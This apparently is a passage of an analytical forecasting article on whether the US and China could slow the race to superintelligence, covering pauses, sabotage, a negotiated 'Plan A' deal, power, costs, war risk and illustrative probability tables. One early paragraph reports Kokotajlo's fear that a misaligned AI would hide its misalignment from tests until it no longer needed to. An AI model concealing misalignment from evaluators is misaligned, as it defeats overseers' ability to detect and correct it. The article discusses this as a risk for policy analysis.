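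Kokotajlo would dispute both assumptions. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he says he expects developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence to study what they have built and perhaps restart some training runs. They couldn't do that in a race lasting one month. He also fears that a badly aligned AI would hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so tests on earlier models might not reveal it.

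Plan A raises a related objection to an indefinite halt, according to Hamamoto. Alignment researchers can learn less while capabilities are frozen, so a race that resumed after a halt would start with less safety progress than one that resumed after Plan A. Plan A also says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

A deal that may collapse can still be worth signing. Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of surviving, and that the risk of disaster is 15% if it does. If a race carries a 75% risk, as Lifland's estimate implies, the deal reduces the total risk to 57.5% even if every collapse ends in disaster. If a race carries a 45% risk, as Greenblatt's estimate implies, the deal reduces the total risk only if the risk after a collapse is below 75%. So the safer someone thinks a race is, the more reason they have to worry about how a deal might end.

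### Who would hold power afterwards

If American companies slowed down alone, today's few leading companies would probably still be ahead afterwards, but with a smaller lead over China. A complete one-year pause would probably leave the two countries about level, but the United States would have more compute for the next stage. American regulation would have a similar effect on the balance between the countries and would also give the US government more power over the companies.

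The sabotage scenario concentrates power the most. The United States merges the staff, chips and algorithms of its main AI companies into one project that the president ultimately controls. If this worked, the United States would have a longer lead than on any other path, but one person would decide how to use it. Plan A also warns that a president might carry out the sabotage without using the extra time for safety.

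The terms of a negotiated slowdown would determine whether America kept its lead. Plan A would let other countries catch up. Hamamoto reports that it leaves 45% of the world's compute and robots to countries other than the United States and China, mainly nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. This would spread power much more widely than a race would, but mostly among countries that already have some power.

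### What a slowdown would cost

The economy could still grow quickly on a slower route to superintelligence. In Plan A's scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such a year, and says that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If he is right, AI will bring smaller gains than Plan A projects, and delaying it will also cost less.

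Some people would gain immediately from a slowdown that moved compute out of research. Citing others' estimates, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use around half their compute for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to about 10%. The companies would then have about 80% more compute for customers and safety work, which should make AI cheaper to use. Investors who had paid for rapid progress would lose money.

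The largest drawback is probably the delay itself. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, a ten-year delay would mean that many people die in the 2030s of diseases it could have cured. By Lifland's estimates, the delay raises the chance of a great future from 10% to 42%, and most people would probably think that worth the wait. Someone who expects a race to go well would see little benefit to weigh against those deaths.

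How countries share the gains may matter as much as the total. In the version that Hamamoto read, each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 from fees on compute and robots, and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The paper calls this a concession to political reality. It would also be hard to persuade China, or any other country that had to accept inspectors, to agree to this split.

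Plan A would not protect jobs either. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s; the figure is 17% in 2038 in the later version that Hamamoto read. A deal that slowed superintelligence but put most people out of work might lose public support long before 2040.

### The danger of war

There is no known published estimate of the chance of war on each path, but sabotage is the most dangerous because it requires one nuclear power to attack another's most valuable project. In the Plan A team's version, cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

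A race could lead to war without anyone planning it. The authors expect that China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise that the United States was about to build superintelligence, and would fear economic and military domination. A voluntary slowdown postpones that moment without threatening anyone. But if China uses the time to catch up, the United States may later feel pressure to recover its lead by force.

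A working agreement should reduce the fear, since each government could see what the other was building. An agreement that failed could be worse than none, because accusations of cheating would come just before a very fast race. Plan A says that militaries would prepare to attack AI projects under any plan, including the one it proposes.

### Building a forecast from parts

Someone who doesn't trust the published figures can build their own by splitting the event into steps. For a negotiated slowdown to begin by the end of 2030 and last at least three years, both governments have to want it, they have to agree on terms, the checks have to be ready, and the deal has to survive. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. All the numbers here are illustrative.

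| Step | Starting value | Range to try | Result over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments want a slowdown | 25% | 5–60% | 0.6–7.2% |
| They agree on terms | 40% | 20–70% | 1.5–5.3% |
| The checks are ready in time | 60% | 40–90% | 2.0–4.5% |
| The deal survives three years | 50% | 25–70% | 1.5–4.2% |

Multiplying the starting values gives a 3% chance. Doubling any value doubles the result, so the most important step is the one whose value could change by the largest factor, which here is whether both governments want a slowdown. Perfect checking equipment would raise the chance to only 5%, but it would be 12% if both governments were certain to want a slowdown.

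The steps tend to succeed or fail together, and this calculation doesn't account for that. An accident that frightened both governments would make them want a slowdown and make them more willing to compromise, pay for equipment and keep to the deal. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of such an accident.

| Step | After a frightening accident | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments want a slowdown | 70% | 10% | 25% |
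| They agree on terms | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| The checks are ready in time | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| The deal survives three years | 65% | 45% | 50% |

The averages equal the starting values in the first table, but the chance of a lasting deal is now 24% after an accident and 0.7% without one, for a total of 6.5%. More than 90% of that total comes from the accident case. Multiplying the averages hid this and gave a total less than half as large. Under these numbers, a forecaster should focus mostly on how likely such an accident is and whether it would frighten Beijing as well as Washington.

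Splitting an event into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is if some steps can be skipped. For example, a deal could begin with a complete pause before the full checks were ready. The 60% for that step should include this possibility.

Timing, however, is a reason to lower the total. Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that a deal signed in 2029, as in Plan A, would come after that point. Such a deal might still limit the damage, but a forecaster who counts only deals signed before full automation would have to reduce the total further.

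### Signs that would change the odds

An event is strong evidence that a lasting deal is coming only if the event would be much less likely otherwise. Suppose the chance of such a deal is 3%, and the two presidents issue another statement about keeping AI under human control. If they would do this 90% of the time when a deal is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises only to about 4.4%. Suppose instead that American and Chinese engineers jointly test monitoring equipment in a working data centre. If they would do this 40% of the time when a deal is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises from 3% to about 20%.

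The table lists signs for each path. The most useful ones require somebody to give something up.

| Path | Signs that it is becoming more likely | Signs that it is becoming less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary restraint** | A second large American company delays pretraining without an accident having forced it to, a Chinese developer pauses, or companies publish binding limits on research compute | Anthropic restarts in January without explaining what it has fixed, or rivals use the delay to take its customers |
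| **Forced slowdown** | Congress lets a regulator block training runs, Beijing orders its developers to limit theirs, or one country credibly threatens to sabotage the other's projects | A court strikes down the chip rental rule, or Washington relaxes its controls without asking for any limit on training |
| **Negotiated cooperation** | The two governments agree on how to recognise a dangerous model, allow a trial inspection, or discuss chips and training limits in the same talks | The dialogue stops meeting, or either government hides a serious incident that the other later discovers |

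Several of these signs could appear in January and February 2027, when Anthropic's delay, the US–China truce and the grace period for chip rentals all run out. Extending the truce would be weak evidence for a slowdown, because both governments want an extension for reasons unrelated to AI risk, but a lapse would be stronger evidence against a deal in 2027. Metaculus has a question on whether the two countries will agree to limit frontier AI, and a large change in its forecast after one of these dates would show that forecasters thought what happened was important.

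The most informative sign would probably be how the two governments behaved in the weeks after a serious accident. If the country where it happened gave the other enough technical detail to check the account independently, both might come to believe in the same danger, and a deal would become much more likely. If it classified the details and blamed its rival, the accident might speed up the race instead.
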